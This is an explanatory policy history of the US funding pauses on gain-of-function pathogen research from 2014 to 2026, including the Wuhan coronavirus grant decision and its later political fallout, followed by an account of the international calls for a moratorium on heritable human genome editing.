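The pause was only half over when the advisers finished their work. On 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House published guidance that closely followed the board's advice. The White House science office could not impose rules on departments, so it could only recommend that each one set up its own review. Each department's funding would resume once it had done so. The health department issued its framework for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, known as P3CO, eleven months later, on 19 December 2017.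 NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause for the NIH the same day.

No other department issued an equivalent framework, so, as Epstein points out, the 2014 pause remained in force for the rest of the government. It officially ended only for the health department, which wanted to fund the work. The continued pause elsewhere probably had little practical effect, since the health department had funded the disputed research.

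The first half of the delay arose because the advisers had to commission a large study of a subject with little data, on a schedule that was unrealistic from the start. The second half arose after they had finished, when the government took 19 months over a task it had expected to take three. No law or deadline forced officials to act, and because the pause continued automatically, they did not have to defend extending it while the policy was unfinished. The exemptions had also released the most urgent projects, which may have reduced the pressure on officials.

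### What the new review covered

Collins said in a statement that the framework "formalizes robust oversight" of research with enhanced pandemic pathogens (NIH 2017). It applied to any pathogen, including Ebola, not just the three kinds of virus covered by the pause. But it covered only experiments likely to produce something both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, whereas during the pause a modest increase in either transmissibility or virulence could stop a project.

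The NIH first had to find that a proposal had scientific merit, and then a group from across the health department reviewed it before any decision on funding. Among the eight criteria reviewers considered, the proposed pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and the scientists and their institution had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents. Epstein calls the pandemic criterion the "No Blue Sky" principle because it rules out dangerous pathogens that scientists have merely imagined. He thinks it is the most important criterion, since studying a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger and offers little protection.

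The framework was weaker than the board's proposal in two respects. The board wanted extra review whenever surveillance or vaccine development produced a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, though it expected most such work to need none. The White House guidance and the health department's framework exempted both activities outright. The White House had also written that research should "satisfy" its principles, whereas the health department told reviewers to "consider" them. Epstein notes that this seemed to let reviewers trade off one criterion against another, though no outsider knows whether they did. Like the pause, the new system did not cover research without federal funding.

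### Whether the pause went too far or changed too little

Opponents said from the beginning that the pause was a disproportionate response to accidents in unrelated research. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, called it "a knee-jerk reaction to a very complex problem". Kawaoka warned that repeated halts would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. When the pause ended, Gigi Kwik Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still worried about the field's future if scientists did not move quickly. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Duprex, who had welcomed a time-restricted process in 2014, described colleagues whose work had been in limbo and who had spent much of their time justifying it.

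The delay supports much of this complaint. A pause planned for one year that lasts more than three uses up most of a typical grant and much of a young scientist's training. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Collins as saying that the 11 remaining studies were "probably obsolete" and that scientists who wanted to resume would probably have to apply again. Fouchier hoped to do so. Officials had still not decided what would happen to a handful of the halted flu and MERS studies, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. It is harder to show that the delay harmed the public. Opponents of the pause could not point to a vaccine or drug that it had held back, though research that never took place leaves little evidence either way.

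Opponents of the research thought the government had used the time to make its existing practice official. Collins came close to agreeing when he told reporters that the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process" and not "a particularly significant change". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that no rule explicitly required the benefits to outweigh the risks. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins center, praised the department-level review but criticised the exemption for surveillance, since a new virus is equally dangerous whatever the reason for making it. He would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the pause ended. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the NSABB, complained that the government had still not decided who should see dangerous results, the question that had started the dispute in 2011.

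Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but thought scientists could always pass one of its main tests, which required them to show that no safer method could answer the same question. If they asked whether a particular bird flu strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, for example, only the dangerous experiment would answer it. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans 2018) develops a similar objection. A different experiment might serve the same purpose, such as protecting public health, without answering the same question, but the framework gave reviewers no reason to look for one.

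The health department's later decisions give this criticism some support. *Research Reviews*, from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, lists all four projects that reviewers examined under the framework. The first two were bird flu projects that the NIH had approved in 2013 and the pause had stopped in 2014. Reviewers considered them in 2018, found that no safer method would be equally effective, and approved them with changes. NIAID released the money in 2019, so the halt lasted more than four years for these scientists. The reviewers rejected the dangerous parts of the other two projects, which reached them in 2019 and 2024. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The department does not publish its reasons, but these decisions show that approval was not automatic.

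The small number of projects is more troubling than the decisions. Epstein writes that the number surprised the people who had worked on the policy. He compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of them probably worked at the same institution, and many may have misunderstood the definition, so the survey may overstate how common this research was. But it is also possible that most of the research the framework was meant to cover never reached the reviewers. The NIH decided which projects to send them, just as it had decided which projects the pause applied to.

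## How the gain-of-function pause was used in politics after 2020

In July 2016 NIH officials decided that the funding pause did not apply to a set of coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The decision attracted little attention until COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. American politicians and scientists then argued, years after the pause had ended, about whether the NIH had broken the government's own rules.

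Their dispute is separate from the question of where COVID-19 came from. The viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from SARS-CoV-2, which causes the disease, to have been its source. Nobody has proved that SARS-CoV-2 escaped from a laboratory or that it spread naturally from animals, and proof of either would not show whether officials applied the pause correctly in 2016.

### The 2016 decision on the Wuhan experiments

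The NIH funded the work through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to Wuhan. The officials' emails about it became public through a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group. The group is critical of the research, but its account, *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, quotes the emails extensively.

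In May 2016, in a progress report that was a month late, EcoHealth told the NIH that its Chinese partners had built two chimeric viruses, which are assembled from parts of other viruses. In September 2015, eleven months into the pause, the partners had put genes from two newly discovered bat viruses into WIV-1, a bat virus related to the one that causes SARS. EcoHealth now wanted to test how well the new viruses infected cells and mice with some human genes. It also proposed making similar hybrids from the MERS virus by giving it bat viruses' spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to enter cells.

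The two NIH employees who managed the grant asked whether the pause applied. That depended on whether the hybrids counted as SARS or MERS viruses, and on whether officials could reasonably expect them to be more harmful or transmissible in mammals. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, argued that the new viruses were "SARS-like" rather than SARS, and that nobody had shown that WIV-1 could infect people. He cited a study in which the SARS virus became less infectious when scientists gave it a WIV-1 spike. According to U.S. Right to Know, he did not mention that the same laboratory had concluded three months earlier that viruses in the WIV-1 group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

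On 30 June the programme officer, Erik Stemmy, asked more than a dozen colleagues on an informal review committee whether they had concerns. Linda Lambert, who headed NIAID's respiratory diseases branch, replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS experiments had more potential for gain-of-function, but she was satisfied with Daszak's promise to stop if a virus became more dangerous. Several colleagues wrote that they had no concerns.

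The NIH told EcoHealth on 7 July that the pause did not apply, but it required the researchers to stop all the experiments immediately and notify NIAID and the Wuhan laboratory's biosafety committee if a new virus showed a tenfold increase in growth. Officials were therefore treating a more dangerous virus as possible but not expected, which the wording of the pause allowed. But they were also relying on the researchers to report the result that would stop their own work.

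After the letter went out, Irene Glowinski, a deputy division director at NIAID, asked whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate approval for its safety level. Dennis Dixon, a branch chief, considered whether the stricter rules for SARS might apply to a hybrid containing a SARS gene. He concluded that a single gene "should be OK" if it was not the only cause of disease. The discussion ended without anyone consulting the programme that enforced the SARS rules.

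EcoHealth disclosed in its report for the fifth year of the grant that one of the hybrids had become far more infectious in the mice than WIV-1 and had at times exceeded the NIH's limit. Steven Massey, a bioinformatics professor who reviewed the emails for the group, concluded that the researchers should have stopped and reported this immediately but apparently had not. The health department suspended the grant in 2024, partly for that reason, and the next year barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

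### The 2021 hearings and the meaning of "gain-of-function"

Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, questioned Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, about the experiments at two Senate hearings in 2021. On 11 May Fauci told him that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. On 20 July Paul reminded Fauci that lying to Congress is a crime and asked whether he wanted to retract his statement. Fauci refused, saying qualified staff had judged that the work was not gain-of-function.

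Paul and Fauci defined "gain of function" differently. Paul meant any experiment that made an animal virus better at infecting people. Fauci, like the NIH, meant research that met the government's criteria for the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) records the NIH's view that the project met neither those criteria nor the ones in the 2017 framework that replaced the pause. It also notes that some people used narrower terms for research on viruses that could cause a pandemic interchangeably with "gain of function", which has a much broader meaning in biology.

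Defenders of the NIH are right that people later applied "gain-of-function" to far more research than the government had paused. Calling the Wuhan work gain-of-function in the biological sense doesn't show that it broke any rule. But the government's narrower meaning also caused confusion. The NIH had paid people in Wuhan to alter viruses, and a listener who knew only the ordinary sense of the words could take Fauci's answer as a denial of this.

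### Whether the pause was only nominal

Opponents of the research believe the Wuhan case shows that the pause never really restrained it. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2025) cites the case as evidence that the rules had failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticised the 2017 framework, called Lambert's interpretation a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause.

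The emails support much of the complaint about process. The 2014 text did not specify whether "SARS viruses" included close relatives of SARS, and officials chose the reading that let the work continue. They decided in about a week, relied heavily on the applicant's account, and sought no formal risk assessment. Deciding that the work was out of scope also let them avoid having to justify it as urgently necessary, which was the test for an exemption.

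The emails do not show that anyone deliberately misread the rules. Lambert and her colleagues seem to have been hasty and too trusting, but they discussed the problem openly among themselves and recorded their reasons. The claim that the pause was nominal is also too strong, since 11 of the projects it stopped never received an exemption.

Defenders reply that officials reviewed the Wuhan work under the rules as written. This is a fair defence of the 2016 decision on the SARS-like viruses, because the test was what officials could reasonably expect, and later results in mice cannot prove that decision wrong. However, officials reviewed the two viruses only after the Wuhan scientists had made them. The defence is weaker for the MERS hybrids. The pause explicitly covered MERS, so Daszak could not argue that the virus was out of scope, and Lambert herself saw the potential for gain-of-function.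 The decision depended on his assurance that the hybrids were "highly unlikely" to cause disease, and on a promise to stop work if a virus crossed a set limit. The researchers apparently did not keep that promise when a SARS-like virus crossed the limit.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 halt

In May 2024 the Biden White House issued a new policy on research with dangerous pathogens. The pandemic and concern about the Wuhan experiments had prompted the change, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science news report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The policy would require special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that campus review committees would have to evaluate many more projects.

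Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter limits, gave the policy an A minus in a New York Times report by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research. Britschgi points out that funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the extra review, as they had in 2016.

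The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump replaced it with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research" with too little oversight. He told agencies to stop funding such research in China and other "countries of concern" and to suspend it elsewhere. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the domestic suspension would last at least until the White House completed a replacement policy. The White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September, to write one.

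On 7 May the NIH stopped accepting new applications for this research and withdrew its rules for carrying out the 2024 policy (NIH, *Implementation Update*). Its next notice, on 18 June, said it would terminate projects in countries of concern and foreign projects without adequate oversight, and suspend all others "at least until implementation of the new policy" (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025, quoted by the University of Maine). The order had tied the suspension to the policy's completion, so the NIH's wording allowed the halt to continue after the policy was finished.

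Elliott (2025), writing for a law review, objected that universities and medical centres had less than two weeks to check thousands of projects, and that researchers had no detailed process for appealing if they lost their funding. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, other experts feared that the order's definition was so vague and broad that it would stop valuable, low-risk studies. Lipsitch, then a professor there, cautiously supported the order.

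In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The suspended work also included antibody studies. Almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses, although fear of a man-made pandemic virus was the main public argument for the halt.

Both opponents and supporters of the research disliked the list. Ebright told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects, and that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu met the new definition. The NIH said it strongly supported the order. Ebright's accusation is unproven, but the list suggests that staff in different parts of the agency interpreted the definition differently. Under the order, institutions that broke the rules could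 also go up to five years without federal research grants, which may have led cautious ones to report almost anything that might qualify.

### The missed deadline and the 2026 ban

The White House missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the discussions he took part in were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

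The U.S. government adopted a policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

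The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that experts think has a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of these outcomes. The government can fund such work if a new review body confirms that it does not belong in the prohibited category and recommends funding it.

Several of the rules address weaknesses in the Wuhan review:

- Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.
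- The review body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations.
- Researchers who find that their work may have become prohibited must stop immediately and tell their funder within 24 hours.

Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work, and the funding agencies set up the review body and make the final decision on grants. The policy also leaves the regulation of privately funded research to a working group, because a wider prohibition would need a new law.

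Critics again disagreed about whether the rules were too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that stopping some of the research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, thought officials could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

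The new policy did not end the 2025 suspension, which the U.S. Government kept in place pending agency guidance and new review mechanisms. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). The NIH gave the shorter one when it told researchers that their projects would remain paused. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included NIH notices up to 16 November but no guidance on this policy, and it still listed the projects as paused, more than eighteen months after the suspension began.

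### The halts of 2014 and 2025 compared

| Part | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Work that could make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous and seriously affect society |
| Existing grants | Voluntary in form, though the NIH withheld the next instalment | Suspended, or terminated in countries of concern |
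| Who applied the scope | Funding agencies | Research institutions and funding agencies |
| Exemptions | The agency's head could grant them for urgent needs | Agencies had to report exceptions to the White House science office |
| Exit criterion | A new federal policy | At first a replacement policy, then also agency guidance and a review body |
| Expected length | Less than a year | 120 days to write the policy |
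| Default at expiry | The halt continues | The halt continues |
| What followed | Extra review for the riskiest work | A funding ban, with review for uncertain cases |

In 2014 the government named three groups of viruses, and officials had to decide whether close relatives of those viruses were covered. In 2025 it described dangerous effects instead of naming pathogens, which closed that loophole but also covered work that few people feared. Both times, the officials who funded the research helped decide what to stop, and opponents of the research accused them of sparing the most dangerous projects.

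The two halts had the same weakness. Each could end only when officials finished a policy, and neither released the money if the officials were late. Trump set a deadline in 2025, which the 2014 halt lacked, but the government faced no penalty for missing it, and the suspended researchers kept waiting. Their prospects were also worse than those of researchers in 2014. Even if the exit criterion is met, a project that falls within the 2026 definition will move from a temporary suspension to a lasting ban.

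### What the pause's design caused

Much of this would probably have happened without the 2014 pause. A pandemic that began in a city where the US government was paying for coronavirus research would have led to hearings, and Congress would have asked why American money went to a Chinese laboratory and how safe that laboratory was. The ban on funding research in countries of concern addresses those questions, and wording the 2014 pause differently would not have answered them.

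Some revision of the rules was likely even without the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service notes that in January 2020 the government asked the NSABB to review federal policies on dangerous research and make recommendations by spring 2021. COVID-19 disrupted that review and probably made the eventual restrictions stricter and more partisan.

The pause changed what politicians argued about. Paul could have called the Wuhan work reckless without it, but the formal halt also gave him a way to challenge Fauci's account of what the government had funded. The text did not make clear which viruses counted as "SARS viruses", so each side had a plausible reading. The NIH's decision also looked worse when it became public because the agency had not published its reasoning, and critics learned how officials had reached the decision from emails released years later in a lawsuit. If the agency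 had published the decision and its condition in 2016, scientists could have challenged its reading of the pause before the pandemic, while the experiments were still under way.

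## The calls for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026

When scientists began calling for a moratorium on heritable genome editing in 2015, nobody was known to have tried it, whereas the gain-of-function pauses stopped experiments that a government was already paying for. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that the change can pass to later generations. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made this plausible because it was cheaper and easier to use than earlier methods.

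### Embryos in the laboratory and in the womb

Most of the calls for a moratorium would stop doctors from transferring an edited embryo to a woman's womb, but would not stop scientists from editing embryos in the lab. A child born after such a transfer may carry the change in every cell, including those that make eggs or sperm, and so could pass the change on. When scientists edit an embryo in a dish, study it for a few days and discard it, nobody inherits the change.

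Researchers can measure in the laboratory how often editing goes wrong, but they cannot confirm that a particular embryo is free of errors. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), an account of a national debate in Pretoria, explains why. Editing can make unintended changes that disrupt other genes. It can also miss some cells, so an edit meant to prevent a liver disease might fail if the unedited cells grew into the liver. Doctors could remove and test a few cells, but the results would not show whether the rest were edited correctly, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

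Few couples would need heritable genome editing. Many of those at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can already use IVF and select an unaffected embryo. When both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75 per cent chance of producing a child without the disease. All of a couple's embryos would inherit a disorder only in very rare cases. A pause on reproductive use therefore does little harm to patients in the short run. This may be why scientists who disagreed over the word "moratorium" still agreed that nobody should go ahead yet.

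### Two calls and a summit in 2015

In early 2015 biologists heard rumours that someone had used CRISPR on human embryos. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* describes the first response, a comment in Nature on 12 March by Edward Lanphier and four co-authors. They asked scientists to agree not to modify human embryos, even for research. Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies and institutions developing gene and cell therapies. His group feared that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development". Gene therapies use somatic editing, which changes ordinary body cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the changes.

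The second call came from a one-day meeting of 18 people in Napa, California, that January. It was published in Science on 3 April, and its signatories included Jennifer Doudna, who had helped to develop CRISPR, and two organisers of the Asilomar conference, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. They wanted to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of heritable editing and to encourage open laboratory research on how well CRISPR worked, according to *Trust in Science*. Later that spring a Chinese team published the experiment behind the rumours, which used embryos that could not have developed into babies. Lanphier's proposal would have ruled out the experiment, but the signatories of the Science letter did not object in principle to such research.

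The Science letter's strong discouragement was only advice, but many people took it for a moratorium. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* calls it a "self-imposed temporary moratorium" and compares it with Asilomar. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium*, read it the same way within days and thought it insufficient. The International Society for Stem Cell Research did use the word "moratorium" that year, but supported laboratory research. The NIH went further and refused to fund any gene editing in human embryos. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* quotes the NIH statement, which described such editing as "a line that should not be crossed".

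In December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. The organisers' closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), became the text that scientists cited most often afterwards. They wrote that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met:

- scientists had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, weighing the risks against the benefits and alternatives;
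- there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

Any clinical use would also need regulatory oversight. Research on embryos could continue, provided nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy.

This was in effect a pause, with conditions for ending it but no end date. The organisers asked the academies to set up a continuing forum and said the question should be revisited regularly, but they did not name anyone to decide when the two conditions had been met. Consensus was the harder condition to judge, because the organisers did not explain how to measure it or whether it had to exist in one country or in many. They acknowledged that each nation would ultimately make its own rules.

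### He Jiankui's experiment

Baltimore and the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge arrived in Hong Kong for a second summit in late November 2018, almost three years after the statement. They learned that one of their invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had ignored it and edited embryos that became twin girls, born a month earlier. He had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

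The organisers questioned him privately and decided to let him speak. He addressed about 400 people and nearly 100 journalists, while more than a million watched online. Baltimore then took the lectern, called the experiment irresponsible and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", as he and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*.

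He Jiankui had also broken the law. According to Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?*, he doctored laboratory results so that HIV-positive men could father the children. A third edited child was born later. He Jiankui served a three-year prison term that ended in 2022. Some Western scientists knew about the work beforehand and even collaborated in it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

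Baltimore and his colleagues thought their 2015 conditions plainly ruled the experiment out. Most other expert bodies that had taken a position also opposed heritable editing for the time being, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of their statements. But the guidance had become more permissive. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested in a report that doctors might one day use heritable editing against certain serious diseases. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that the academies neither urged anyone to start nor called for a moratorium or prohibition.

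Under the 2017 report's terms, clinical trials had to wait for peer-reviewed research on the risks and benefits, and scientists were to consider them only for compelling medical reasons, where no reasonable alternative existed, and with maximum transparency and strict oversight. A secret attempt to make healthy embryos resistant to HIV fell far short of those terms. But a scientist who believes he has met a list of conditions can take it as permission, and no official body was responsible for telling him he was wrong.

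The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), listing faults including an inadequate medical reason, a poor study design and a lack of transparency. They repeated that clinical use was irresponsible "at this time", but they also said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

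### The proposal of 2019

On 13 March 2019, a group led by the geneticist Eric Lander published a call in Nature for a global moratorium. The group's members came from seven countries and included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Some of them had signed the Science letter of 2015. As the Los Angeles Times (2019) explained, the moratorium would cover only the editing of sperm, eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. Laboratory research and somatic treatments could continue.

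Lander and his colleagues proposed two stages. In the first, nations would voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period. According to MIT Technology Review, they suggested that five years "might be appropriate". After that, any nation could permit a particular use, but only if it had first taken the steps summarised in *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*:

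- It would give public notice of what it was considering and discuss the purpose with other countries.
- It would carry out a transparent evaluation to establish whether the use was justified.
- It would make sure that there was broad agreement within the nation that the use was appropriate.

The evaluation would have to cover safety, efficacy and benefit. Nations could reach different decisions, as long as they acted openly and respected that the question affects the whole species. A coordinating body, either independent or part of the World Health Organization (WHO), would support the arrangement but have no power to forbid anything.

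The authors wanted more than a safety review because the effects would be hard to undo. Once edited people have children, a harmful change can be removed from the population only if every carrier avoids passing it on. The authors also worried about pressure on parents to enhance their children and about discrimination against people with disabilities. But they took no position on whether heritable editing should ever happen, writing that "at this stage, no outcomes should be foreclosed."

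Unusually, heritable editing would remain off limits in each country after the five years until that country had completed the three steps for a specific use. This protected the public better than a halt that lapsed. It also gave researchers more than the open-ended conditions of 2015 had, because they would know when a government could first consider an application, though not when it would approve one. The combination confused reporters, who described different parts of the plan. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the moratorium had "no firm expiration", while The Transmitter described it as a temporary halt of about five years.

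NIH director Francis Collins said his agency "strongly agrees" that an international moratorium should begin immediately, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology also supported the moratorium. Other scientists and institutions whose support might have mattered as much withheld it.

### The quarrel over the word "moratorium"

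Doudna had helped write the 2015 letter but did not sign this one. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the world now needed international requirements, with consequences for anyone who broke them. She told the news site STAT that she favoured strict regulation that ruled out heritable editing until scientific, ethical and social questions were settled. In her view, a moratorium is indefinite and "provides no pathway toward possible responsible use".

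Baltimore, the Harvard geneticist George Church and George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, also opposed a moratorium. According to BioEdge, they argued that nobody could enforce it and that it was unclear how long it would last and who had the authority to end it. Baltimore had chaired the Hong Kong committee that proposed the translational pathway, and Doudna and Daley had been members, so all three already had an alternative to defend.

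The presidents of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society responded on the day the proposal appeared. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they said they shared the concerns raised in the proposal and repeated that clinical use would be irresponsible for now, but they did not endorse a moratorium. They pointed to a new international commission that would define criteria for deciding whether to permit proposed trials.

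One of the leaders of the WHO's expert committee told reporters that "a vague moratorium" was not the answer. The committee proposed a global registry of gene-editing studies, with funders requiring registration and journals refusing to publish unregistered work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* called this "not reassuring", because the committee had taken up neither the moratorium nor the public debate. A registry would also have depended on researchers like He Jiankui disclosing their plans, although a voluntary moratorium would have had the same weakness.

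Some people disliked the word "moratorium" itself. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker said that a moratorium would reinforce a "pernicious aura of dread" around genetic changes. Doudna feared that it would discourage open discussion. Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire defended the proposal in an essay for The Hastings Center, replying that it would make time for discussion, which would be difficult once clinics were running trials.

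One reader of their essay pointed out that Lander's conditions were almost the same as those in the 2017 report and the Hong Kong statement, only less rigorous, and asked what the word "moratorium" added. Getz asked in reply what anyone gained by avoiding it. He thought a clear name would help deter rogue experiments. Another reader observed that a moratorium already existed in practice, since almost everybody agreed that clinical use should not happen yet, and urged people not to be "squeamish" about saying so.

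The complaint that the conditions were the same is only partly right.

| | 2015 summit | 2018 summit | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period without any clinical use | None | None | Yes, perhaps five years |
| Evidence needed | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Risks addressed, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, a plan for long-term follow-up | A transparent evaluation showing that the use is justified |
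| Public agreement needed | Broad societal consensus | Attention to societal effects | Broad consensus within the nation, after public notice and international discussion |
| Who decides | Each nation | Each nation, with strict independent oversight | Each nation |

The Hong Kong organisers had asked for more detailed medical evidence than Lander's group did, but they had dropped consensus from their criteria. The academies' presidents restored it in their 2019 reply. Lander's group also wanted a period in which no nation would consider an application, however good its evidence.

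The critics were right that the proposal left important things open. Lander and his colleagues had suggested five years without insisting on it, and no outside body would check a nation's claim to have reached a consensus. But the statements that Baltimore and Doudna had signed also had no fixed period and no outside check. The charge that the moratorium offered no route to responsible use was wrong, since Lander and his colleagues had described one. Some campaigners who backed the proposal did want a permanent ban, but Lander stressed that a moratorium was not the goal, as the Center for Genetics and Society reported.

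### The translational pathway

A translational pathway for heritable editing is a list of what scientists and doctors must do to take it from the laboratory to a first trial. The Hong Kong committee wanted standards for laboratory evidence and for the accuracy of edits, a way to assess practitioners' competence, enforceable rules of professional conduct, and close work with patient groups. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge say several later reports filled in the details, including one from the academies in 2020 and one from the WHO committee in 2021.

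Supporters of the moratorium thought the pathway skipped the question of whether heritable editing should happen at all. Getz argued that the pathway had moved on to how it should happen, while Lander's group had left each nation to decide whether it should. The difference matters because a committee that spends years specifying how to run a trial safely makes the trial seem like the natural next step, and people who object on principle have no obvious place to say so.

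Unlike most moratoria, though, a pathway describes the evidence that would count, so researchers can work towards it. The two could have been combined in a fixed halt during which experts wrote detailed criteria for ending it. Instead, the pathway's supporters produced criteria without a formal halt, while Lander's group proposed a halt with rather general criteria.

In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argued that neither an international moratorium nor ordinary law was likely to stop determined people. They preferred to build an "informed adaptive consensus" among the scientists and clinicians in the field, and to use existing indirect forms of regulation.

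The third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organisers wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that the necessary rules and safety standards were still missing. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge later wrote that they knew of no attempts since He Jiankui's, but they were reluctant to credit the summit statements for this. Their caution is sensible, because fear of prison, national laws and the small number of couples who need the technique may explain the restraint just as well.

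The 2019 proposal suggested a five-year moratorium, which would have ended in 2024. No international moratorium was in force, but some writers began to treat 2024 as a real deadline. Chin, Nguma and Ahmad published criteria for future trials on the basis that the moratorium was about to expire. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a reply by a medical ethicist, called these criteria unduly restrictive and also described a five-year international moratorium, which it said had resulted from He Jiankui's experiment. The proposal had still led people to expect the debate to reopen by 2024.

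### The ten-year call of 2025

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. They had met scientists, ethicists, patients, company executives and religious leaders in Washington that March. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* presented the call as an extension of the 2019 proposal. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* noted that the call had no legal force and was meant to guide national legislatures.

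The organizations explained the ten-year length only briefly. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said that scientists lacked the tools to make the technique safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The length was therefore a forecast of how long the technical problems would last. The organizations also argued that the technique met no compelling medical need, since somatic treatments were improving quickly, and that society needed time to discuss the ethics.

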